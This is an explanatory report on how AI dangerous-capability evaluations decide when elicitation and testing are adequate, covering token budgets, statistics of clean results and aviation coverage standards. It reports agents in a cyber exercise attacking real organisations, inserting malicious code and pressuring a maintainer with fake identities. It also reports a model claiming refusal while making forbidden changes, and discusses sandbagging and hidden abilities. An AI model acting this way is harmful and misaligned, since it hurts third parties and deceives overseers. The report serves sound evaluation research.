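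AISI's own published estimates were among those that turned out to be too low. AISI had estimated how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing by testing them with a simple agent program and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledged that both choices lowered the scores, but kept the cap to make models comparable, because without it they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they could manage. With 50 million tokens, the estimated trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

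Better agent software probably contributed to the gains in the joint study. AISI and Irregular raised the budget and gave the models a way to condense their earlier work at the same time, so they could not say exactly how much each change contributed. They found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of software. Before November 2025, extra budget had rarely changed the results, because many models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. An evaluator who had checked that a budget was sufficient for one of those models could not have assumed it would be sufficient for the next.

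Researchers knew about such gains before these agents existed. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart warned that evaluators might miss some ways of improving a finished model, citing a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. That survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates models that can make use of tens of millions of tokens on one task.

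The recent measurements cover token budgets and repeated answers, mostly in fields where a model can check its own work by running code. They do not show how much fine-tuning would add, or how far the results apply to biology. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less where feedback is missing, slow or noisy, as it often is in a laboratory. If so, a biology evaluator might learn more from a few hours of expert guidance than from another 40 million tokens.

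### Stopping when returns diminish

The safety-case template includes the claim that evaluators did not under-elicit the model's capabilities. To support it, evaluators need a rule for when they have done enough elicitation. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR (2024) proposed a rule that depends on why the model fails.

The evaluators first run the model on practice tasks, separate from those used for the final score. They read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses, or it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Tradeoffs have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model that checks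 every step may run out of tokens, but checking less may lead to more mistakes.

Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. They can also stop if they have dealt with the five most important causes and new ones keep appearing. They then run the final tasks. If a spurious failure occurs during these, they fix it and run the task again, continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

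An outside reviewer can check much of this by reading the records, so it comes closer to an adequacy criterion than a promise of "best efforts" does. METR also suggests asking a second team to try to beat the score, and testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators cannot recover the hidden ability, they have reason to doubt their results when they find no dangerous abilities in other models.

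The rule still leaves a lot to judgement. METR accepts that a real failure may be due to poor agent software that would take considerable work to improve. A skilled team might therefore see an easy fix where another team sees the model's limit, and the two could reach different verdicts even though both followed the rule. That makes the rule unreliable by Goodenough and Gerhart's definition. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

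The procedure also takes time. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could reach this level of elicitation within a month. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for less than three weeks before delivering its report.

Evaluators can define "diminishing returns" more precisely by measuring the slope of the score. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the token budget. But a score can stay flat before it rises. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have found none at 10 million or 20 million tokens, and could have stopped there. AISI also counts how many of the attack's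 32 steps a model completes, which can show progress earlier.

When one elicitation method stops improving results, others may still help. On HealthBench, a much larger token budget barely helped, but letting models submit more than one answer raised the share of conversations on which they reached a good score by 14.2 percentage points. A very precise score can also mislead if it comes from a poor setup. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends testing when an estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators can use it to decide when they have run a given setup often enough, but it doesn't check whether the setup is good.

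A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its score could level off well below its ability.

### Matching the attacker's effort

Another rule is to stop when the evaluators have put in as much effort as the relevant attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart use this standard to judge whether elicitation for misuse is adequate. If the evaluators fail to elicit dangerous help after that much effort, they can draw a specific conclusion, such as that a person with $1,000 and no access to the model's weights would probably not get it either.

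For cyberattacks, $1,000 pays for more runs than many evaluations use. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, runs in the March study cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The template's non-expert could pay for about a hundred average runs. If each run had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred runs would be over 99 per cent. An evaluator who gave the model five attempts would have less than a 25 per cent chance of seeing a success.

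The strongest models can now carry out some long cyberattacks cheaply. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that, in every run they completed, both models broke into the hardest simulated network AISI had built. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real attacker would face harder conditions, but the cost of computing would not be the main obstacle.

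Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts produce 1 success with a budget of $1 per attempt, 20 successes with $10, and 32 successes with $40. The costs per success are then $100, $50 and $125. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget that minimizes this figure, which here is $10 per attempt. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, and it shows what an attacker looking for value would spend. But an attacker set on one particular target may pay more, and stopping at $10 would miss the 12 extra successes at $40, which are the ones that matter for an inability argument.

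Money is also only part of an attacker's effort. Many novices get less from a model than it can provide, so a test that matches a typical novice's effort will elicit less capability than one that matches a persistent novice's. Attackers also share their methods. If an expert publishes a good agent program, thousands of novices can use it the next day, and an evaluation that assumed they would write their own prompts is out of date. No evaluator could match the effort of a state with up to $1 billion to spend.

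### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators can also leave a safety margin for capabilities they fail to elicit. For example, a developer that considers a score of 60 dangerous and expects later improvements to add 15 points would strengthen its safeguards at 45. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators aim to predict what a moderate amount of extra work could achieve without doing all of that work in advance, and they are asked to declare that any margin they use is sufficient.

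It is hard to choose how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do cyber tasks that take a person 8 hours. The developer finds that the model can do 2-hour tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, allows for a threefold improvement, and concludes that the model is below the threshold at 6 hours. In AISI's figures, raising the budget to 50 million tokens multiplied the task length by seven, which would put this model at 14 hours. A margin based on earlier models' gains would probably have been too small, because newer models gain more from extra computing.

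Multiplying the score by a margin also does not work when the score is zero, as it often is in a clean result. The evaluator would then need to measure how close the model came to succeeding, for example by counting the steps it completed, or use easier tasks on which it sometimes succeeds. METR has outlined research that could help to set the margin. Until such research covers the newest models, the margin a developer chooses is partly a guess.

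### Why there is no known maximum

The list of elicitation methods, unlike the list of statements in a program, has no fixed length, because anyone can write a new agent program or a better prompt after the evaluation ends. An evaluator who has tried every listed method has covered only those known at the time, so a safety margin has to allow for methods not yet invented. Under METR's rule, evaluators stop when they run out of easy ideas, which may happen long before attackers do. A limit based on an attacker's budget sets a definite dollar amount, but that amount buys more tokens each year as prices fall.

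Evaluators may not find the limit of even a single elicitation method. In the March study, each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by roughly the same amount. Suppose a model succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks at $10 a run and gains 4 percentage points with each doubling. Reaching 50 per cent takes five doublings, or $320 a run. The gains must shrink at some point, because no success rate can pass 100 per cent, but if success rates are still rising when the money runs out, evaluators cannot tell where that point is.

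Evaluators can still report what they covered. McFadyen and colleagues and AISI both recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against computing used, not only the final score. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model is still solving new tasks as its budget grows. For a clean result, it would make sense to combine the rules by setting the minimum effort according to what the attacker can afford, continuing past it while the curve is rising, and repeating the test when much better agent software appears.

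### What developers commit to

Developers' published safety frameworks give outsiders little basis for judging whether the developers elicit capabilities thoroughly enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

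Elicitation belongs to the analysis and evaluation of risk, where the median score was 17 per cent. A developer that matched the best-scoring developer on every criterion would still have scored only 39 per cent in that area, the lowest such figure of the four areas graded. The area also includes how developers define the risk they will accept, so the 17 per cent is not a grade for elicitation alone. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining that risk. A developer that has not stated how much risk is acceptable cannot explain why 10 million tokens are enough for elicitation and 50 million unnecessary.

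Stelling and colleagues graded developers' written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises. Some developers, including Anthropic, have since changed their policies. Still, when an evaluation finds no dangerous capability, readers need to know the actual limits it set on tokens, attempts and tools. AISI found in March that some organisations report these limits but that the practice was not yet consistent.

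### Realism and containment

Some elicitation methods are dangerous to use. To measure what a model could do for a capable attacker, AISI used to give agents open internet access and switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise, agents had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation.

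Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also did such things when their instructions were correct.

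During the incident, one agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the first agent's accounts and files. Repeated attempts are no longer independent when one run can help the next, so evaluators cannot use the simple formula for the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed their design. It could then resume most of its evaluation work. Irregular also paused some tests after it mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. OpenAI reported that the model exploited a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation.

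Real attackers can use the internet to download new tools, look up recently published flaws and trick an employee into running a file. If evaluators block all of this, they protect the public but test a weaker attacker than the one they are worried about. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought it obvious that the agents should not have had open internet access. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that they can quickly revoke, and not rely on prompts or the model's own safeguards for containment.

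Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism by storing copies of common tools inside the test network and simulating a code-sharing site and its maintainers. AISI has already used simulations to study whether GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. However, a simulation includes only what its designers thought to add, as with the simulated laboratory in Astra's biology tests.

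These restrictions matter much less when a model succeeds. The two Astra models showed that they could break into Zero Energy, even if they might have done more with fewer restrictions. The restrictions matter more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. To interpret such a failure, a reader needs to know which tools, websites and actions the evaluators blocked, and whether those would have been available to an attacker.

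## What a clean result says about what was not tested

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, but one more attempt might have succeeded. Evaluators can use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the chance of success, but that limit holds only if further attempts would resemble the ones they ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding at every attempt, and no attempt affects another. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10 per cent, 50 failures in a row would happen only about once in 200 tests, so evaluators who see 50 failures can reject a rate that high. By convention, they reject every rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution to:

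(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty clean attempts give a limit of about 6 per cent, and 299 lower it to 1 per cent. The rule overstates the limit for very small tests. With five clean attempts it gives 60 per cent, while the exact limit is 45 per cent.

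| Success rate per attempt | Clean attempts needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1% |

The last column shows why a low rate may not be reassuring. Even at 0.1 per cent, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

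This weakens the rule that evaluators can stop once they have matched the attacker's effort. Suppose each makes 100 attempts and all of the evaluators' fail. The evaluators still cannot reject a success rate at which 100 failures in a row have a 5 per cent probability. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the evaluators would need about 58 failed attempts, with no successes, for each attempt the attacker can make (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95). At $10 a run, they would have to spend about $58,000 to test against an attacker with $1,000.

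Trials with human participants give much weaker limits because they are small. If nobody in a group of 76 succeeded, the limit would be 3.9 per cent, which would allow up to about 390 successes among 10,000 similar people who tried.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change readers' minds, which they cannot learn from a limit alone. The calculation compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses, for example one that a model gives harmful answers at some rate and another that it does so at half that rate. The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the result should change the odds between the hypotheses.

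Suppose a reader considers two possible failure rates equally likely, and then sees a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, the result moves the odds to about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower one. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the odds move only to 1.3 to 1. At 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, they barely move.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. A clean result would have to change the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 when it is 0.01 per cent. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014 per cent, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not double the odds. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds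 of evidence for harms that rare.

Kaur also finds that for common harms a clean result outweighs a single observed failure. At a rate of 1 per cent, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate. This comparison concerns how often a model does something, not whether it is able to do it.

The same calculation works for a red-team campaign. Suppose a campaign detects the harmful ability in 90 per cent of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of models that don't. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts do when the rate is 0.1 per cent. If the false-alarm rate were 85 per cent, as it might be if red-teamers counted any mention of a pathogen as dangerous, five clean campaigns would cut the odds by less than that one does. Improving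 the method is therefore often more useful than adding prompts.

To learn how often a method finds an ability, evaluators need to test it on positive controls, which are models known to have the ability. Few developers report such tests. Even if a method found the ability in all ten of ten controls, it could still miss up to 26 per cent of capable models by the same 95 per cent standard. Assuming no false alarms, evaluators could then count on a clean result to lower the odds that a new model has the ability only by a factor of about four. The result might lower the odds by less if the new model hid its ability and the controls did not.

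Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different person or a new random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Testers can estimate the probability of some very rare outputs more efficiently than by running more trials. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then corrected for the alteration when they calculated the event's original probability. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the experiments whose results were easiest to check. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate applied to one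 fixed prompt. The tester also has to know which event to look for.

### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns the claim that a model lacks an ability into a formal test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate in advance, then checks whether the results rule out a true success rate that high. The rule of three covers the case of no successes. The paper's exact test also allows for a few, so an evaluator who sees one success can still put the rate below 1 per cent, but needs 473 trials instead of the 299 needed with no successes.

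They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, 100 trials cannot show that a model's success rate is below 1 per cent, because even if the model fails every trial, the upper limit on that rate is 3 per cent. Too few trials can also make a safe model fail the test. If a test runs 299 trials and allows no successes, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about a quarter of the time.

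Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses after every trial and stops once it is high or low enough to favour one of them. They report that this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. An evaluator who wants to distinguish a success rate of 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent, with about a 5 per cent risk of error either way, needs 628 trials under a fixed plan. A sequential test can stop after 326 if none has succeeded, and takes roughly 400 on average if the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

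Testing more abilities creates more chances of a mistake. If 20 abilities sat exactly at the threshold and the evaluator tested each with a 5 per cent risk of error, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 64 per cent. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 20. Each ability then needs 597 clean trials to show a rate below 1 per cent, about twice as many as without the correction.

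### When trials are not independent

All these numbers assume that each trial adds new information. Test authors often write several versions of the same question, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if questions in a family are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. For n questions in families of m, the usual estimate of the number of independent trials is:

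n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions in 10 families of 50, and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives 500 ÷ 25.5, or about 20 independent trials. If the model fails every question, the upper limit on its success rate is about 14 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for 500 independent questions.

Kaur treats this formula as a rough guide and prefers a model in which each family has its own success rate. A standard version of that model, the beta-binomial, gives a limit of about 7 per cent in this example, which is still more than ten times the limit for independent questions. Evaluators also cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because the results do not vary when every answer is a failure. They would need partial scores or results from other AI models.

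Developers rarely publish enough for readers to make this correction. In documents from nine developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and trials, and none of the documents described how the trials were related. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to problems, but not the share of answers that were problematic.

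### Repeated runs of the same task

Running one task many times shows how misleading a single clean run can be. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents 20 office tasks, such as updating customer records, and checked whether they made irreversible changes they were not supposed to make. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared it before and after. The study covered 2,128 runs of nine models.

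No model caused damage in every run of any task. In the development tests, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage, and on average 80 per cent of each combination's runs were clean. In a smaller confirmatory test with five such combinations, the figure was 57.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate of about 16 per cent, four runs are slightly more likely than not to all be clean, and an evaluator needs about 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the damage.

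The figure of 18 is uncertain because it is based on five events. The lower end of Khurdi's 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is 5.3 per cent, and at that rate an evaluator would need about 55 runs. Khurdi also chose tasks likely to cause damage some of the time, so the results do not show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. The study measured harmful mistakes rather than dangerous abilities, but a small number of runs can also miss an ability that appears only occasionally.

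Khurdi also found that other ways of grading the runs would have missed failures. Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs of one task while stating that it had refused. A grader who read only its statements would have recorded 12 safe refusals. In the confirmatory test of the same task, the original benchmark's automatic checks passed 18 of 20 runs in which Khurdi found damage, because the checks looked at only a few columns of the database.

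Successes that the grader misses raise the upper limit on the true success rate. If a grader recognises only one success in ten, 299 trials with no recorded successes put the true rate below about 10 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent a perfect grader would give.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Suppose a model will help with a dangerous task only if the prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. An evaluator who tries 299 random numbers will almost certainly get a clean result and conclude that the success rate is below 1 per cent. This is correct for random numbers, which succeed one time in 100 million, but an attacker who knows the number will succeed every time.

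A success rate is always relative to how the inputs were chosen. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on the rate for another unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the two. By one measure of wording, prompts in two public safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' requests. The benchmark prompts might still resemble attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to compare them with.

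*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves when a limited number of tests can support a broader claim. If the evaluator knows how often each kind of input occurs, random samples are enough to estimate a model's average performance. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of settings if the settings are unrelated, but much more slowly if they overlap enough.

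The claim that no prompt can draw out a dangerous ability is a claim about every possible input. Wu and colleagues show that, in general, no practical number of tests can distinguish a perfect model from one with a few errors, because all the errors may lie among inputs that nobody tried. This is true even of fairly simple logic circuits. To support the claim about prompts, evaluators would need to know something about how the model works that links the inputs they tried to those they did not.

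Red-team campaigns come closer to what attackers do, but a campaign that finds nothing is still evidence only about attackers who search in roughly the same way.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Test results can also give clues about what the tests missed. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

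Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies of 12 species, four of which appear only once. To estimate the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species, the Good–Turing method divides the number of species seen once by the number of butterflies caught, which gives 4 ÷ 100, or 4 per cent. If many species had appeared only once, there would probably be many more still to find.

A related formula estimates how many species are missing by squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice. If four species appeared once and two appeared twice, the estimate is 4² ÷ (2 × 2), or four missing species.

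*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by running huge numbers of automatically generated inputs through it. The inputs correspond to butterflies, and the paths they take through the software correspond to species. In one example, 63.6 million inputs ran through an image-processing library in 12 hours without causing a crash. They took 4,944 different paths, including 447 that only one input took, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. Any crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance of a crash could be no higher than that.

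After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. The estimated number of paths was less stable. At 12 hours, the second formula implied a total of about 6,370, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate was 5,408. Böhme also limits these estimates to inputs the fuzzer could generate, so they do not cover an attacker with a different tool.

For a clean result, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit on the chance of success than Good–Turing does, if the trials are independent. Suppose a model fails 200 runs of a dangerous task, and evaluators sort the runs by the approach the model took. If 12 approaches appear only once, the next run has about a 6 per cent chance of showing a new one, while the rule of three limits the chance of success to 1.5 per cent. Evaluators can still use the 6 per cent estimate to tell that the model is trying new approaches,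 which is a reason to continue. If no approach had appeared only once, they might learn more by changing the prompts or tools.

To use the method this way, evaluators need a consistent rule for deciding when two approaches are the same. If they treated every run as unique, the estimate would be 100 per cent. They also need many runs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence, the Good–Turing estimate is within 36 percentage points of the true value for 200 runs and within 5 points for 10,000. The estimate is often much closer in practice, but evaluators with 200 runs cannot assume that it will be.

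There are several ways to adapt the method to AI:

- *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how much knowledge a language model has but has not yet expressed, such as theorems it could name. This suits knowledge that a model can list better than skills it has to demonstrate.
- *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) sets a minimum number of examples for each situation, so a situation that appears only once in the tests may still count as poorly covered.
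- Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop.

The last of these addresses the common mistake of recalculating an ordinary 95 per cent limit after every test and stopping as soon as it looks low enough. A developer who does this will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by imagining a gambler for each possible rate of new failures. The gambler wins a little money when a test shows no new failure and loses money when a test shows one. If the rate really were that high, the gambler would rarely get rich, so a large enough fortune is grounds for rejecting that rate.

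In its basic form, the method needs inputs drawn at random from the model's future use, a reliable way to recognise failures, and a rule for deciding which failures are new. Li and colleagues tested it on records of coding agents, a setting where developers can collect real requests. Developers can also sample from a different set of inputs and correct for the mismatch if they know how those inputs differ from future use. For dangerous capabilities, future use includes attackers whose requests nobody has recorded, so evaluators would have to guess how their test inputs differ from it.

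### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of very rare failures decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

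Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet a requirement like the flight system's. The remaining faults become harder to find, and finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years.

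They found an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handled only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. Some AI evaluations have a similar advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Running 30,000 short questions is practical, but 30,000 long agent projects would be very expensive, and a laboratory trial with 30,000 people is infeasible.

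Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They found that an observer who knew nothing about a system beforehand, and then saw it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

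An attacker may be able to make as many attempts as the evaluators did. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with no other information should put the chance that such an attacker succeeds at least once at about 50 per cent. The rule of three allows a chance as high as 95 per cent.

To claim much more than this, observers need strong reasons for confidence before the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours can claim a 50 per cent chance of a million failure-free hours only if they believed roughly the same thing before testing. A good record with similar projects adds confidence slowly. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent, and only if the ninth project resembles the others. AI developers would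 find that resemblance hard to show for a much more capable model.

A good record and a long clean test together support a stronger claim than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was usually modest. They concluded that engineers could not demonstrate extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Engineers could use such a system with limited confidence, lower the requirement, or not use it.

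Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work nearly two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought that its main message still held. They rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubts were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers' software could tell a right result from a wrong one. Extra runs do not help with either problem. For example, an automatic checker that looks at the wrong columns of a database will make the same mistake in each of 30,000 runs.

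## What safety standards require, and how capability evaluations compare

Nobody has measured the failure rate of the software that airliners rely on. Butler and Finelli calculated that no practical test is long enough to demonstrate fewer than one failure in a billion hours, so aviation regulators judge how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, was published in 2011 and largely kept the coverage rules of its predecessor, DO-178B. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains those rules. Hayhurst and colleagues note that statistical methods of quality control work well for physical devices but do not apply to software, which is partly why the industry relies on coverage to decide when it has tested enough.

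### How aircraft developers use coverage

Before any testing, a safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines what the tests have to cover.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements the tests must cover | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
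| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

High-level requirements describe what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Testers write tests from both kinds, including tests of abnormal conditions, and check that every requirement has at least one test. They measure which parts of the code the tests ran only after this check.

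If the infusion pump were an aircraft system, its testers might find some lines that no test had reached. There are three main explanations:

- **A missing test.** The requirements mention a low-battery alarm, but nobody tested it. The testers add a test.
- **A missing requirement.** The programmer made the alarm wait two seconds so that a passing air bubble would not set it off, but nobody wrote this down. The developers write the requirement, check that the delay is safe, and test it.
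- **An unintended function.** A leftover service code mutes every alarm. The developers remove it, or show that nobody can trigger it in use.

The testers must not write a test just to run the lines that the existing tests missed. Someone who designs a test by reading the code tends to take the code's output as the right answer, so the test passes even if the code is wrong.

Tests based on requirements have a different weakness, because the people who write them may not know how the programmer wrote the code. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of software that monitors a stop light. One programmer might report red when the red lamp is on, and another might report red when neither green nor yellow is on. Both versions work as long as one lamp is lit. If the power fails and all three go dark, only the second reports red. A test with all three lamps dark would show the difference, but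 three tests with a different lamp lit in each would satisfy MC/DC for either version without revealing it.

### Whether MC/DC is worth its cost

In a 1999 aviation industry survey, more than 75 per cent of respondents said that the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74 per cent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Dupuy and Leveson report in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* that critics also argued that MC/DC had nothing to do with safety and found no errors that functional testing would miss.

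Dupuy and Leveson tested these claims on software for the HETE-2 satellite by adding tests to a functional test suite until it satisfied MC/DC. The additional tests found important errors. They took relatively large resources, but not significantly more than reaching a lower level of coverage. This is good evidence against the claim that MC/DC never finds anything new, though results from one satellite are not enough to estimate how often it does.

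Much of the extra work comes from a small share of the code. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five level A aircraft systems contained 20,256 logical expressions. About 81 per cent had only one condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. Only 1.5 per cent had more than five conditions, but two expressions had at least 36. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can be met with as few as 37 tests.

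Programmers can make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting decisions into shorter ones. The pump alarm's decision, "A and (B or C)", needs four tests. If the programmer first stores the result of "B or C" as "fault" and then writes "A and fault", three tests satisfy MC/DC for both decisions: the pump running with the line blocked, the pump running normally, and the pump off with the bag empty. None of them checks that the alarm sounds when the bag runs out while the pump is running. A tester working from the requirements should write that test anyway, but after the split, MC/DC coverage is complete without it.

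The tools that measure coverage can also be wrong. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, published a study in which a prototype set of checks found anomalies in all three coverage tools examined.

MC/DC is most useful for complicated logic, as a check on tests that are already good. Inozemtseva and Holmes based their doubts about stricter criteria on ordinary Java programs and randomly drawn test suites.

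### Cars and industrial equipment

Other industries also require more coverage where failures would be worse. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, has four levels, with 4 the most demanding. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars and grades hazards from A to D by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Its most demanding grade is D, whereas aviation's is A.

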